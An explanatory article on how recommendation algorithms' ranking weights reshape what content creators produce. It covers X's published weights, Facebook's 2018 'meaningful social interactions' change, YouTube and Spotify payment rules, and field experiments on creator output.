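# How recommendation algorithms influence what content creators make

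## How can a system that only ranks posts affect which posts get made?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a platform, such as the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in an Instagram feed, or the next song on a streaming service. The items come from creators, which here means anyone who makes something the system may show, from a hobbyist to a newspaper. The Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that a recommender "merely matches users to the content generated by creators", so what viewers get out of it depends on what creators decide to make.

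Creators decide which posts to make, and their decisions depend in part on how the system ranks posts. A creator who wants viewers has reason to find out what the system recommends and make more of it. When enough creators do this, the system has a different set of posts to rank.

### From the content pool to the feed

The content pool is every item available for recommendation at a given time. On a large platform, the pool is too big to score in full each time someone opens the app, so the system first makes a shortlist. This process is easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, because X has published large parts of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and found that it gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opens the "For You" timeline. Some come from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest among posts from accounts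 the user doesn't follow, using models of the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that X has flagged as unsafe.

The ranker, the part of the system that scores items and puts them in order, then works through the shortlist. For each post a model estimates how likely this particular user is to do various things with it. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the notes to its May release, among them liking, replying, reposting and following the author, but also muting, blocking and reporting. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

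score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Mutes, blocks and reports carry negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The feed is the top of this list, with advertisements mixed in. Other platforms work similarly. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of reporting by the New York Times, gives a TikTok formula of the same form, with terms for predicted likes, comments and playing time.

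A weighted sum like this is a ranking objective, the quantity engineers build the ranker to maximise. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) points out that the probabilities are forecasts. The weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth, and the platform can easily change them. X lowered the weight of a reply from 13.5 in its 2023 code to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026, which put a like at 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance of an action, not the number of people who have already taken it, and that a rare action needs a large weight to make any difference to the score. The August weights therefore don't mean that X counts one reply as ten likes.

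The system logs what the user does next, including clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. This measured activity is called engagement. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses both explicit signals, such as a like or a comment, and implicit ones, such as viewing a post, to make its predictions. TikTok also uses other people's behaviour. If two users have engaged with the same two videos and one of them has watched a third, the system may predict that the other will engage with it too. Engineers retrain the model on such logs so that its predictions keep up with recent behaviour. However, the logs record reactions only to posts that somebody made and that the system then showed.

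### What creators gain, and what they can see

Exposure is the amount of viewer attention that the ranker sends to an item or a creator. The resulting audience can bring income, because some platforms pay creators a share of their advertising revenue and sponsors pay for access to a following. Many people also just like the recognition. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators deal with hateful comments, describes engagement that comes through recommendation as critical to both their popularity and their income. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes some producers who have nothing in particular to express. They want traffic and a revenue share, so they study what the algorithm promotes and make content that fits. Boutilier and co-authors note in *Recommender Ecosystems* that some creators may prefer steady traffic or a varied audience to the largest possible one.

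Ranking affects most creators by changing how much exposure they get. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compared three ways of ranking in a simulated social network. Nearly every active creator reached at least one user under all three, because followers provide a minimum audience. The ranking mainly determined how much visibility each creator received.

Creators see the ranking only from outside. They can compare the views, likes and comments on their own posts, and they can read what platforms disclose by choice or by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. But creators have seldom known the weights, which determine how much each predicted reaction counts toward a post's ranking. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 ranking weights in X's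 2025 release were zero by default, while X set the real values outside the published code. A reader of the code could work out which reactions the system predicted, but not which ones raised a post's ranking.

X published weights in August 2026, and the same month Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians and marketers what the code meant for video, replies and links. Mick, an X user, reads every release with the help of an AI model and reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* which weights have changed and how people should take this into account when they post. X has also been testing a tool that shows users whether it has restricted their posts, as Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool*. Knowledge of the weights quickly becomes outdated because platforms tend to change them often, according to *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight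 First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release. The analysis also raised the risk that publication would help people game the ranking.

Elsewhere, creators rely more on inference. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* reviews research which found that creators often believe more views, likes, comments and shares lead to wider promotion, and that some think the algorithm favours provocative content and adjust their own accordingly. These beliefs can change what creators post whether or not they are correct, so reading the ranker's code is not enough to determine its effect on creators.

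### Direct and indirect influence

A ranking directly affects viewers by determining which posts they see, and most public argument about feeds concerns this effect. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item on a Stanford-led study, reports a typical finding, that X's algorithm treats outrage as interest and fills people's feeds accordingly. Such an effect would exist even if no creator noticed how the ranking worked.

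The indirect channel affects viewers by changing what creators make. It can reach people whom the direct channel misses, since somebody who avoids the recommended feed and reads only a few chosen accounts still reads what those accounts decide to post. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) models both channels in one mathematical framework, in which recommendations alter the internal states of viewers and creators. These states include viewers' preferences and creators' decisions about what to make and whether to take part at all. Dean, Dong and colleagues observe that most simulators for recommender systems leave out the creators' side and treat the available content as fixed. A designer who tests a new ranking in such a simulator will therefore find no effect on creators.

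Creator adaptation, meaning any change in production that people make in response to the ranking, alters the pool in three ways:

- Existing creators alter their content, in subject, tone, format or the care they take over it.
- They produce more of it, or less.
- Creators enter or leave.

A ranking system can affect creators in several ways at once. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows viewers only posts above a minimum quality. In the model, able creators put in just enough effort to meet the minimum, and less able ones stop posting.

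Viewers can be worse off when creators leave, even if each recommendation looks correct. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two creators and eight users. Five users are closer in taste to one creator and three to the other, and the recommender sends each user to the closer one. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period quits, so the creator with three users leaves. Those three users then have only the other creator's work, which is further from their taste.

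### An explainer and a provocation

In a made-up example, a given viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a calm explainer and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For a provocative post, the chances are 0.06 for a like and 0.04 for a comment.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score with comments weighted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explainer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
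| Provocative post | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

If likes and comments count equally, the explainer ranks slightly higher, because it leads by 0.04 on likes and trails by 0.03 on comments. The order reverses once a comment counts for more than one and a third likes. With a weight of 1 for likes and 5 for comments, the explainer trails by 0.11.

The platform may have had a decent reason for raising the weight. Writing a comment takes more effort than tapping a button, and Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought. They compared posts from the 2024 American election with the same total engagement. Replies made up 46.4% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to credible sources, compared with 33.0% on posts linking to dubious ones. But people wrote those posts under the weights of the time, so the figures are weak evidence about what people would write in order to collect comments.

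Suppose a hundred creators each post once a day, half of them making explainers and half making provocations, and all viewers have the same tastes. The shortlist holds twenty posts in the same proportion as the pool, ten of each, and the feed has ten places. Under equal weights, the feed consists of ten explainers. On the day the comment weight goes up, it consists of ten provocations. A real feed would change less sharply, because predictions differ by viewer and by post. The change in the feed comes entirely through the direct channel, because creators are still making the same kinds of posts.

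The people who write explainers then look at their figures. Suppose that after two months, twenty of the fifty have switched to provocations, ten have quit, ten post only every other day, and ten post as before. That leaves fifteen explainers a day. Meanwhile, fifteen newcomers have seen what does well and started posting provocations too, which brings those to 85 a day. The pool still has 100 posts a day, but the split between explainers and provocations has gone from 50-50 to 15-85.

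The platform restores the old weights, which produced a feed of ten explainers two months earlier. An explainer again outscores a provocation, 0.11 to 0.10. But the shortlist of twenty now contains three explainers and seventeen provocations, so the feed shows those three explainers and seven provocations.

There is also little to bring the old pool back quickly. The creators who quit no longer check their view counts. Those who switched have gained followers who came for the provocation and may not stay for anything else. If the platform doesn't announce the change, creators have to infer it from weeks of results. Provocative posts can also still reach the feed because explainers have become scarce. A provocative post on the shortlist now has a 7-in-17 chance of a place in the feed, whereas under these same weights it used to have none. Given time, the pool might return to its old mix or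 settle somewhere in between, depending on how much effort and money each kind of post takes to make and on what other creators do. Economists and computer scientists have built equilibrium models to study how these factors interact.

Throughout the example, the ranker only put existing posts in order. On any given day, no choice of weights could have produced a feed with four explainers when the shortlist had only three. Over two months, however, the ranker's influence went beyond choosing among existing posts, because changing one weight changed which posts there were to choose from.

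## What do creators do to be recommended?

The creators in the made-up example had only their own view counts to guide them. Working creators also have detailed statistics, other people's videos and plenty of advice, some of it for sale. They use these to guess what ranks well, then change a thumbnail, the opening of a song or the tone of a campaign post accordingly.

### How creators learn what ranks well

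Most creators can start from their own statistics. YouTube says it bases recommendations on what their audience watches and for how long, what viewers like, dislike or mark as "not interested", and satisfaction surveys. It advises creators to study YouTube Analytics rather than look for a "secret code". Analytics might show that half the viewers leave after forty seconds, but it can't show whether a different opening would have brought the video more recommendations. So creators experiment. They change the title or the thumbnail, the still image that viewers see before they click, and see whether views change. YouTube has a tool that shows different thumbnails for one video to different viewers. Without such a tool, comparing views before and after a change is unreliable, because views also depend on the news, the season and what else people uploaded that day.

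Copying popular videos takes less work, since anyone can see which videos in a field have millions of views and borrow their subject, length or thumbnail style. But failures are much harder to notice than hits, and many failed videos may have had the same features.

Creators also share explanations of how the algorithm works. Researchers call these folk theories, the beliefs people form about a system they can't inspect. For *Creator-friendly Algorithms* (2023), Choi, Kang, Lee and colleagues interviewed 14 YouTube creators and ran design workshops with 12. The creators' theories affected whether they chose to work with the algorithm or against it. The paper describes a cycle in which a creator picks a strategy, sees how the video does and carries the resulting expectations into the next one. Some creators got stuck in a run of poor results and low expectations. In the workshops, creators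 proposed ways to control the algorithm, fairer ways of evaluating their work and help with stress. The interviews show that some creators reason this way, but the sample is too small to estimate how many do.

Organisations with money hire specialists. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) traces this hiring at American newspapers. The New York Times named its first social media editor in 2009, and in 2023 it advertised for an editor to keep its biggest stories visible in search results. Similar jobs spread through large newsrooms in the second half of the 2010s. Video makers can turn to "retention strategists", who advise on how to keep people watching.

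Creators don't always act on their beliefs about what the algorithm promotes. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver gave 584 creators from an online survey panel a scenario involving hateful comments. Each creator rated three responses (deleting, replying and ignoring) for their effect on safety, the creator's public image and algorithmic promotion, and said how likely they were to use each one. They thought replying would help promotion most and deleting would help least. But the expected effect on promotion did not predict which response they would choose, while expected benefits for safety and image did.

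The survey recorded what creators intended to do in an imagined situation involving hate speech, where people have strong reasons to ignore the algorithm. Those reasons don't apply to choosing a thumbnail. A good public image also tends to bring engagement, so some of the creators who put their image first may have been indirectly helping their ranking.

### Shorter songs and longer videos

Music and video length are two of the best-known examples of creator adaptation. In both, payment rules matter at least as much as ranking.

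Spotify counts and pays for a stream once someone has listened for 30 seconds, and a six-minute song earns no more per stream than a two-minute one. Musicians therefore gain if listeners stay past 30 seconds, and shorter songs allow more paid streams per hour of listening. A recommender that counts early skips against a song adds to the pressure to start songs quickly.

Hit songs have become shorter, and so have their introductions. The average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, lasted about 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 and about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018. The music researcher Hubert Léveillé Gauvin measured 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average instrumental introduction shrank from more than 20 seconds to about five. But Spotify opened in the United States only in 2011, 25 years into that period, so streaming can't explain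 the whole decline. The fall in song length could also reflect changes in taste or genre. In 2024, Spotify kept its rule that a play counts only after 30 seconds and added another, under which a track earns recording royalties only if it reaches 1,000 streams in a year.

YouTube encouraged creators to make longer videos. In 2012 it began to rank videos by how long people watched them, having previously relied more on clicks. It also allowed mid-video ads only in videos of at least ten minutes, a minimum it lowered to eight in 2020. Extra minutes could therefore bring creators both more recommendations and more ad revenue, and viewers grew used to videos padded to just over ten minutes.

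The advertising rule is the easier of the two to test. If creators respond to it, video lengths should cluster just above ten minutes before 2020 and just above eight afterwards. Watch-time ranking gives creators no reason to aim for either length. A general rise in length is weaker evidence, since it could also come from faster connections or more people watching YouTube on a television.

YouTube now gives creators reasons to make both very long and very short videos. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that videos over an hour long are going viral, including a three-hour Nigerian film with more than 20 million views. Arthur Leopold, who runs the advertising company Agentio, told Digiday that long videos earn money for longer, while Shorts, YouTube's short-form videos, bring in new viewers. Creators receive 55% of the subscription money allotted to their long videos and 45% of that allotted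 to their Shorts, according to Google's *New Opportunities to Earn and Changes to the YouTube Partner Program*.

YouTube has tied Shorts pay more closely to recent output. A channel used to qualify for a share of Shorts revenue once and then keep it. From February 2027 it will need 10 million qualifying views in the previous 90 days, and YouTube will check every month, according to PPC Land's *YouTube cuts Shorts pay for channels under 10M views from February 2027*. YouTube is also testing a monthly bonus for selected creators in six countries who upload Shorts on a consistent schedule, with extra money for views, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026). Both measures encourage creators to post more, though neither changes the ranking.

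### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around what it called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively consuming content. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), also reported a business reason, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

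The company scored interactions with points and arranged the feed to maximize them. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. He cited a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals were doing poorly, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to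 make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two of the company's researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They claimed to avoid such attacks where they could, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on Facebook.

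This evidence is stronger than a trend in song lengths because the people who changed their posts named the ranking as their reason, but it is still testimony. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an obvious motive to blame Facebook. The one count that Hagey and Horwitz give for Spain comes from Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which measured a 43% increase in the percentage of insults and threats on public political pages in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The clashes could account for much of that increase.

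Facebook disputed the Journal's reporting. Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the articles contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to Facebook's leaders and employees. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. Stone's point is fair about society at large, but it doesn't address whether parties changed their posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to acknowledging that they did when he said that any optimization gets "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways.

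Outside researchers have looked for the effect in larger datasets. In 2019 the tracking company NewsWhip found that abortion, religion, guns and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook, though Nieman Lab, reporting the findings, cautioned that such content might have risen anyway. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) studied a much longer period in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They obtained lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, gathered 193 million posts published by a sample of those pages and groups between 2012 and 2023, and used a language model to label each post as political or not. They then fitted a statistical model to the data from before January 2018 and forecast what would have happened without that month's change.

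The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast over the first year and 22.1% above it over four years. A 15.5% increase would turn a share of 20% into about 23%. The number of political posts barely differed from the forecast. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. However, their data consist of posts that pages published, whether or not Facebook showed them to anyone, so filtering feeds wouldn't remove posts from the data. The estimates fit better with pages publishing less non-political material. If the number of political posts held steady while their share rose by 15.5%, the total number of posts must have been about 13% below the forecast.

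On that reading, the main adaptation was that people who covered topics other than politics posted less or gave up. The method can't isolate the ranking as the cause, though. It uses a forecast from earlier data and counts everything unexpected after January 2018 as an effect of the change, but the four-year window includes a pandemic and a presidential election.

Publishers' main fear had been losing traffic. According to figures from the data firm Comscore, cited by Hagey and Horwitz, BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and that of Breitbart, a right-wing news site, fell 46%. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared the visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook with those from Twitter, which had not changed its algorithm, and found no measurable effect of the January change. Their central estimate is a 4% drop, but the margin of error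 allows for a drop of nearly 20%, and their data end in March 2018.

Chiou and Tucker did find an effect of a less publicised change in December 2017, when Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that openly ask people to like, share or vote. Visits from Facebook then fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, a result significant only at the 10% level. Newer sites lost more. They also found some evidence that sites with better search optimisation recovered faster, as one would expect if those sites adapted more quickly.

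Facebook has since abandoned much of the 2018 formula. By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher, as *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) notes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news then became less visible. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring political content back. The feed still relies on predictions of what each user will engage with, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. It now also includes posts from pages and groups the user doesn't follow, as Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains, so it is less focused on friends and family than it was in 2018.

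### Reposted clips and YouTube's answer

Facebook added a ranking rule to counter engagement bait. YouTube is at an earlier stage of dealing with reposted clips. Some channels cut a funny moment from another person's livestream, or a short segment from a popular video, and post it as a Short with little or no change. This takes little effort, and the material has already proved popular.

YouTube had tried to discourage copying through its payment rules. Search Engine Land describes a clarification that listed content that couldn't earn money, including readings of other people's articles and music altered only in pitch or speed. On October 1, 2026, YouTube turned to how it ranks videos. *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it would reduce the reach of videos that people re-upload from other creators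 "without adding anything of your own". Meta and X had recently made similar changes, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026).

The reposted clips stay on YouTube, but fewer people should come across them. Oberoi (2026), in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*, expects creators who cut clips from their own long videos to keep their reach. Reposters can also keep theirs if they add commentary, distinctive editing or storytelling. The easiest response would be to add as little as possible, and YouTube has tried to prevent this by ruling out "minor technical edits or template-based changes".

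It is unclear how much a reposter must add. *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* (Rijo, 2026) points out that YouTube's rule applies to whole channels that "primarily" repost, but gives no ratio of original to borrowed videos and no period over which they are counted. YouTube has not said when the change takes effect, and channels cannot check their standing. Instagram looks at whether most of an account's posts over a rolling 30 days are original, and shows users their status. A precise rule lets creators do the minimum, as the ten-minute advertising threshold did. A vague rule makes that harder, but it also leaves honest creators unsure whether they comply.

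Some creators approve of others reposting their work. Tubefilter, a news site about online video, reports that the streamer N3on is spending millions on people who clip his broadcasts. N3on treats these clips as advertising, but YouTube's systems may have trouble distinguishing them from stolen ones, and the announcement lists no exception for them. Two months on, it is too early to know whether reposters are adding commentary, making their own videos or leaving.

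### When creators are wrong about the ranking

Creators respond to what they think the ranking does, and they can be mistaken, as publishers may have been in 2018. In a survey of 49 American publishing executives, 53% said they were changing their Facebook strategy because of the News Feed changes, according to Digiday's *Majority of publishers aren’t worried about Facebook’s algorithm changes*. But if Chiou and Tucker's central estimate is right, the January change had reduced news sites' traffic very little by March.

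The weights that X published in August 2026 are also easy to misread. A creator who wrongly took them to mean that one reply is worth ten likes might start asking followers questions constantly. X would then have more posts asking questions, even though it did not rank posts the way the creator imagined.

If creators have correctly worked out that comments raise a post's rank, a platform can lower the weight on comments and expect them to notice eventually. If they are following a rumour, changing the weight may have no effect, and the platform has to change their minds. Announcements can also work quickly. Shen found that the slant of American newspapers' online headlines moved towards that of their print headlines immediately after Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had reduced political content.

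Creators abandon some wrong theories after trying them and losing views, but others are hard to disprove. In late 2025, Gutelle (2025) reported on a suspected shift in Shorts recommendations towards newer uploads and had asked Google for comment. According to *YouTube Shorts Algorithm Update*, a post by TunePocket, a company that offers music and tools to video makers, creators were seeing YouTube show their Shorts far less often after 28 to 30 days. The post advises them to publish more often.

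The theory may be true. But if it is false and thousands of creators take the advice anyway, their new Shorts will compete with older ones and draw views away from them. Creators will then see in YouTube Analytics that their older Shorts are losing views, as they expected, and will have every reason to upload more.

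## How much of the change in content is caused by the ranking?

The Polish party that blamed Facebook's ranking for its negative posts could not know what it would have posted under the old ranking. Nobody can observe this directly, and other things usually change at the same time as a ranking. Audiences' tastes change, platforms start paying for different things, and better phones and editing software make some kinds of content cheaper to produce.

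Platforms also change their rankings in response to what is already popular. Instagram began to promote video in 2022 partly to win over people who were watching it on TikTok. Creators who then posted more video may have been responding to the new ranking or to the popularity of video that led to it.

Comparing one creator with another doesn't solve the problem. Creators who get a lot of exposure also tend to post a lot, but someone who posts a lot gives the ranker more to show, and a big news event can increase both a person's posting and their audience. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, met a similar difficulty in data on 104,719 creators who use Patreon, a site where fans pay for extra content. What a creator earns there is a product of three things:

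earnings = attention on the creator's main platform × share of that audience who pay × payment per fan

The ranking directly affects only the first, and the data contain only the product. Among creators who relied on Instagram, earnings became more unequal between 2021 and 2024. A bigger role for algorithmic recommendation could explain this, but so could a change in which creators used Patreon.

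One solution is to find posts that differ in rank for reasons unrelated to their content. Moehring found a discontinuity in the ranking formula in Reddit's published code that makes it possible to estimate how a post's rank affects the number of comments it receives. To study how engagement in turn affects what people post, researchers have mostly relied on experiments in which a platform treats a random group of users differently.

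### Extra exposure for random creators

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from a random third of these users by 16. The users could not see the boost or how many people saw their tweets, only the likes, replies and retweets they received. The researchers then counted how much each user tweeted in the two weeks after the boost ended.

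Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets during the experiment, compared with 269 for the rest. Afterwards they wrote about 0.7 more tweets each, or 1.7% more than the other users' average of 38. The increase was small partly because most of the extra engagement went to a minority of users. The median user received eight engagements in both groups, so the boost can't have done much for a typical user.

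Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated the response to each additional engagement. One more like, reply or retweet led to 0.042 more tweets on average, or one tweet for every 24 engagements. The median estimate was 0.009, or one tweet for about every 110 engagements. An extra engagement also increased time spent on Twitter over two weeks, by 2.36 minutes for the most responsive 1% of users and 0.12 minutes for everyone else. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but to use Twitter on fewer days. These figures are predictions based on users' characteristics, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without an extra like.

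The experiment measured how much people posted, and its design gave them little reason to change what they posted. Twitter boosted all of a user's tweets equally, whether they were jokes or political arguments. The 1.7% is also not an estimate of what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone, because multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of tweets unchanged.

Hu, Huang and Zhang's *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* reports a second experiment, on a short-video platform in Asia where about 99% of creators have fewer than 1,000 followers. For two weeks in the spring of 2022, the platform raised the ranking weight of videos by roughly 480,000 of these small creators and left it unchanged for a similar number. The first group received 266% more exposure than the second and uploaded 5.87% more videos.

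Viewers liked and commented on the favoured creators' videos at about the same rate as on other creators' videos, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the favoured creators made more videos without lowering their quality. This is weaker evidence than the figure for uploads. The like and comment rates come only from creators who uploaded during the experiment, fewer than one in five. Also, a video that reaches more people may reach people who are less interested in it, so quality could have improved even if the like rate stayed the same. The favoured creators replied to comments on their own videos 37% more often per video, which Hu and colleagues count as extra effort, but creators with more viewers probably had more comments to answer.

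Creators who had the most views before the experiment each added more videos than other creators did, but their increase was smaller relative to their usual number of uploads.

In both experiments the platform changed the ranking. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, instead manipulated the attention that a ranking can bring. Srinivasan used about a thousand automated accounts to post comments written by a language model under the posts of randomly chosen Reddit users, and tracked what some 90,000 users posted over the following week. Most people on Reddit are anonymous and earn nothing from their posts, so the experiment comes close to separating the desire for attention from the hope of income. Users who received three extra comments posted 15% more and were more likely to post again at all, but users who received six showed no increase.

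The second result is odd if people want attention. Srinivasan found that other users voted down more of the comments in the six-comment group and more often accused the commenters of being bots. Well-received comments increased posting, while badly received ones reduced it. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but it was proposed afterward, and the comparison between well-received and badly received comments is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

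Srinivasan found much larger effects in an analysis of two billion Reddit posts. People whose posts went viral (reached the top fifth by upvotes) posted 183% more per day over the next month than people whose posts did not. In a sample of 9,000 TikTok creators, the figure was 190%. The two groups had been posting at similar rates beforehand, and the increase began suddenly and then faded, so a gradual improvement in skill is unlikely to explain it. But a burst of interest in some event could produce both a viral post and a month of frequent posting, so the experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect.

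In Srinivasan's data, the first 20 upvotes have a large effect on how much people post, and the next 200 add comparatively little. This could help explain why Twitter's large boost had such a small average effect, if most of the extra engagement went to people who already had plenty.

A rough way to compare the experiments is to estimate how much output rises when attention doubles. Srinivasan cites an earlier Facebook experiment in which 10% more likes and comments led people to create 0.7% more posts. If every doubling raises output by the same percentage, that result implies about 5% more posts per doubling. The small-creator experiment implies about 3% and the Twitter experiment about 1%. These estimates are not strictly comparable, because one experiment measured exposure and the others engagement, and the Twitter experiment began counting output only after the boost had ended. All three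 suggest that people's output changes much less than the attention they receive.

These are short-term responses to unannounced changes. A creator who gets more views for two weeks may think it was luck, while one who expects the higher exposure to last has much more reason to buy a camera or quit a job. Two weeks is also too short to say much about who starts posting and who stops. A sample of existing accounts excludes newcomers, and Twitter's experiment included only people who tweeted while it was running. In the small-creator experiment, the 5.87% may combine active creators posting more with dormant ones starting again.

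### Creators are also viewers

A ranking can affect creators without changing their exposure, because most of them also watch other people's posts. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, using another large video platform, which they call Platform V. They randomly selected 15% of its most popular creators, fewer than one in 2,000 of all creators. For eight days in January 2021, the recommender system left those creators' videos out of the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of users. Another tenth saw their normal feeds.

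Zeng and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the two groups who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. Users who do both supplied about 90% of the platform's videos. Those whose feeds were missing some star creators spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos than those in the other group. The typical creator in their feeds had about a quarter fewer followers.

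The experiment compares two groups of viewers who differed in what they saw. Removing the stars may have made room in feeds for other videos, but those could come from users in either group, so extra exposure can't explain why one group uploaded more than the other.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why it mattered. People who watch less have more time to make videos. People who see creators who are less popular may also think they have a decent chance of succeeding themselves, whereas a feed full of stars can be discouraging. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers' model of how users divide their time reproduces the experimental results well, but it assumes that people compare their own popularity with that of the creators they see, so the good fit doesn't establish that they do.

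The extra videos attracted about as much engagement as the control group's videos, and the people who made them did not gain followers, so it is doubtful that the increase would last. People who upload more because success looks achievable may stop if they don't succeed, and eight days is too short to tell whether they would.

When stars leave a platform, the effect appears to be the opposite. Hu and colleagues review a study of Twitch, the livestreaming site, in which a star's departure reduced viewing and other creators' effort for several months. In another study they cite, the remaining creators cut their contributions by 17% to 20% after a star left, mostly by posting less rather than quitting. A departing star may take viewers along, which would shrink everyone's audience. On Platform V, the audience stayed, and most users could still see the stars.

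### Instagram promotes video

None of these experiments rewarded one kind of post over another, so they are weak evidence on whether creators change their subject, format or tone. To test that, a platform would have to randomly assign creators to different ranking rules and keep the rules in place long enough for creators to work out what did well. The closest thing to such a test is Instagram's promotion of video in 2022, but it applied to everyone, so there was no comparison group.

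On May 3, 2022, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced a test of a more immersive feed that featured video more prominently. On June 30 the company said it would turn almost all videos into Reels, its short-video format. Many users objected. The photographer Tati Bruening started a petition to "Make Instagram Instagram again", which Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner shared, and in late July Mosseri said Instagram would reconsider.

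*The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) uses 23,283 posts that 20 French newspapers and magazines published between February 2022 and April 2023. It estimates that the share of posts with video, which had been about 22%, rose by five percentage points after the first announcement (the paper calls this 5%). That is an increase of more than a fifth. The number of video posts nearly doubled by the end of the period while the number of picture posts hardly changed, so the outlets mostly added videos to what they were already posting.

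Most of the increase came late. The video share was about four percentage points higher in May and June, close to its old level in July, and six points higher from August onwards, after Instagram had promised to reconsider. Bauer and Soulié attribute the delay to learning. Video costs more to make than pictures, and the outlets could not be sure that it would be worth the expense. Newsrooms may well need months to hire video staff and change their routines. But a long delay also leaves more time for other causes to affect the video share, and video was becoming more important on other platforms too.

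Most of the average increase also came from eight of the twenty outlets, among them *Le Monde*, *Les Echos* and *Elle*, which went from 18% video to 34%. The other twelve, some of which had always used a lot of video and some very little, barely changed. All twenty faced the same new ranking, so something else must explain why only eight changed. The small number of outlets also makes the estimate less certain than it looks. The statistical test treats 7,157 daily observations as independent, although one newsroom's decision to invest in video would affect hundreds of them.

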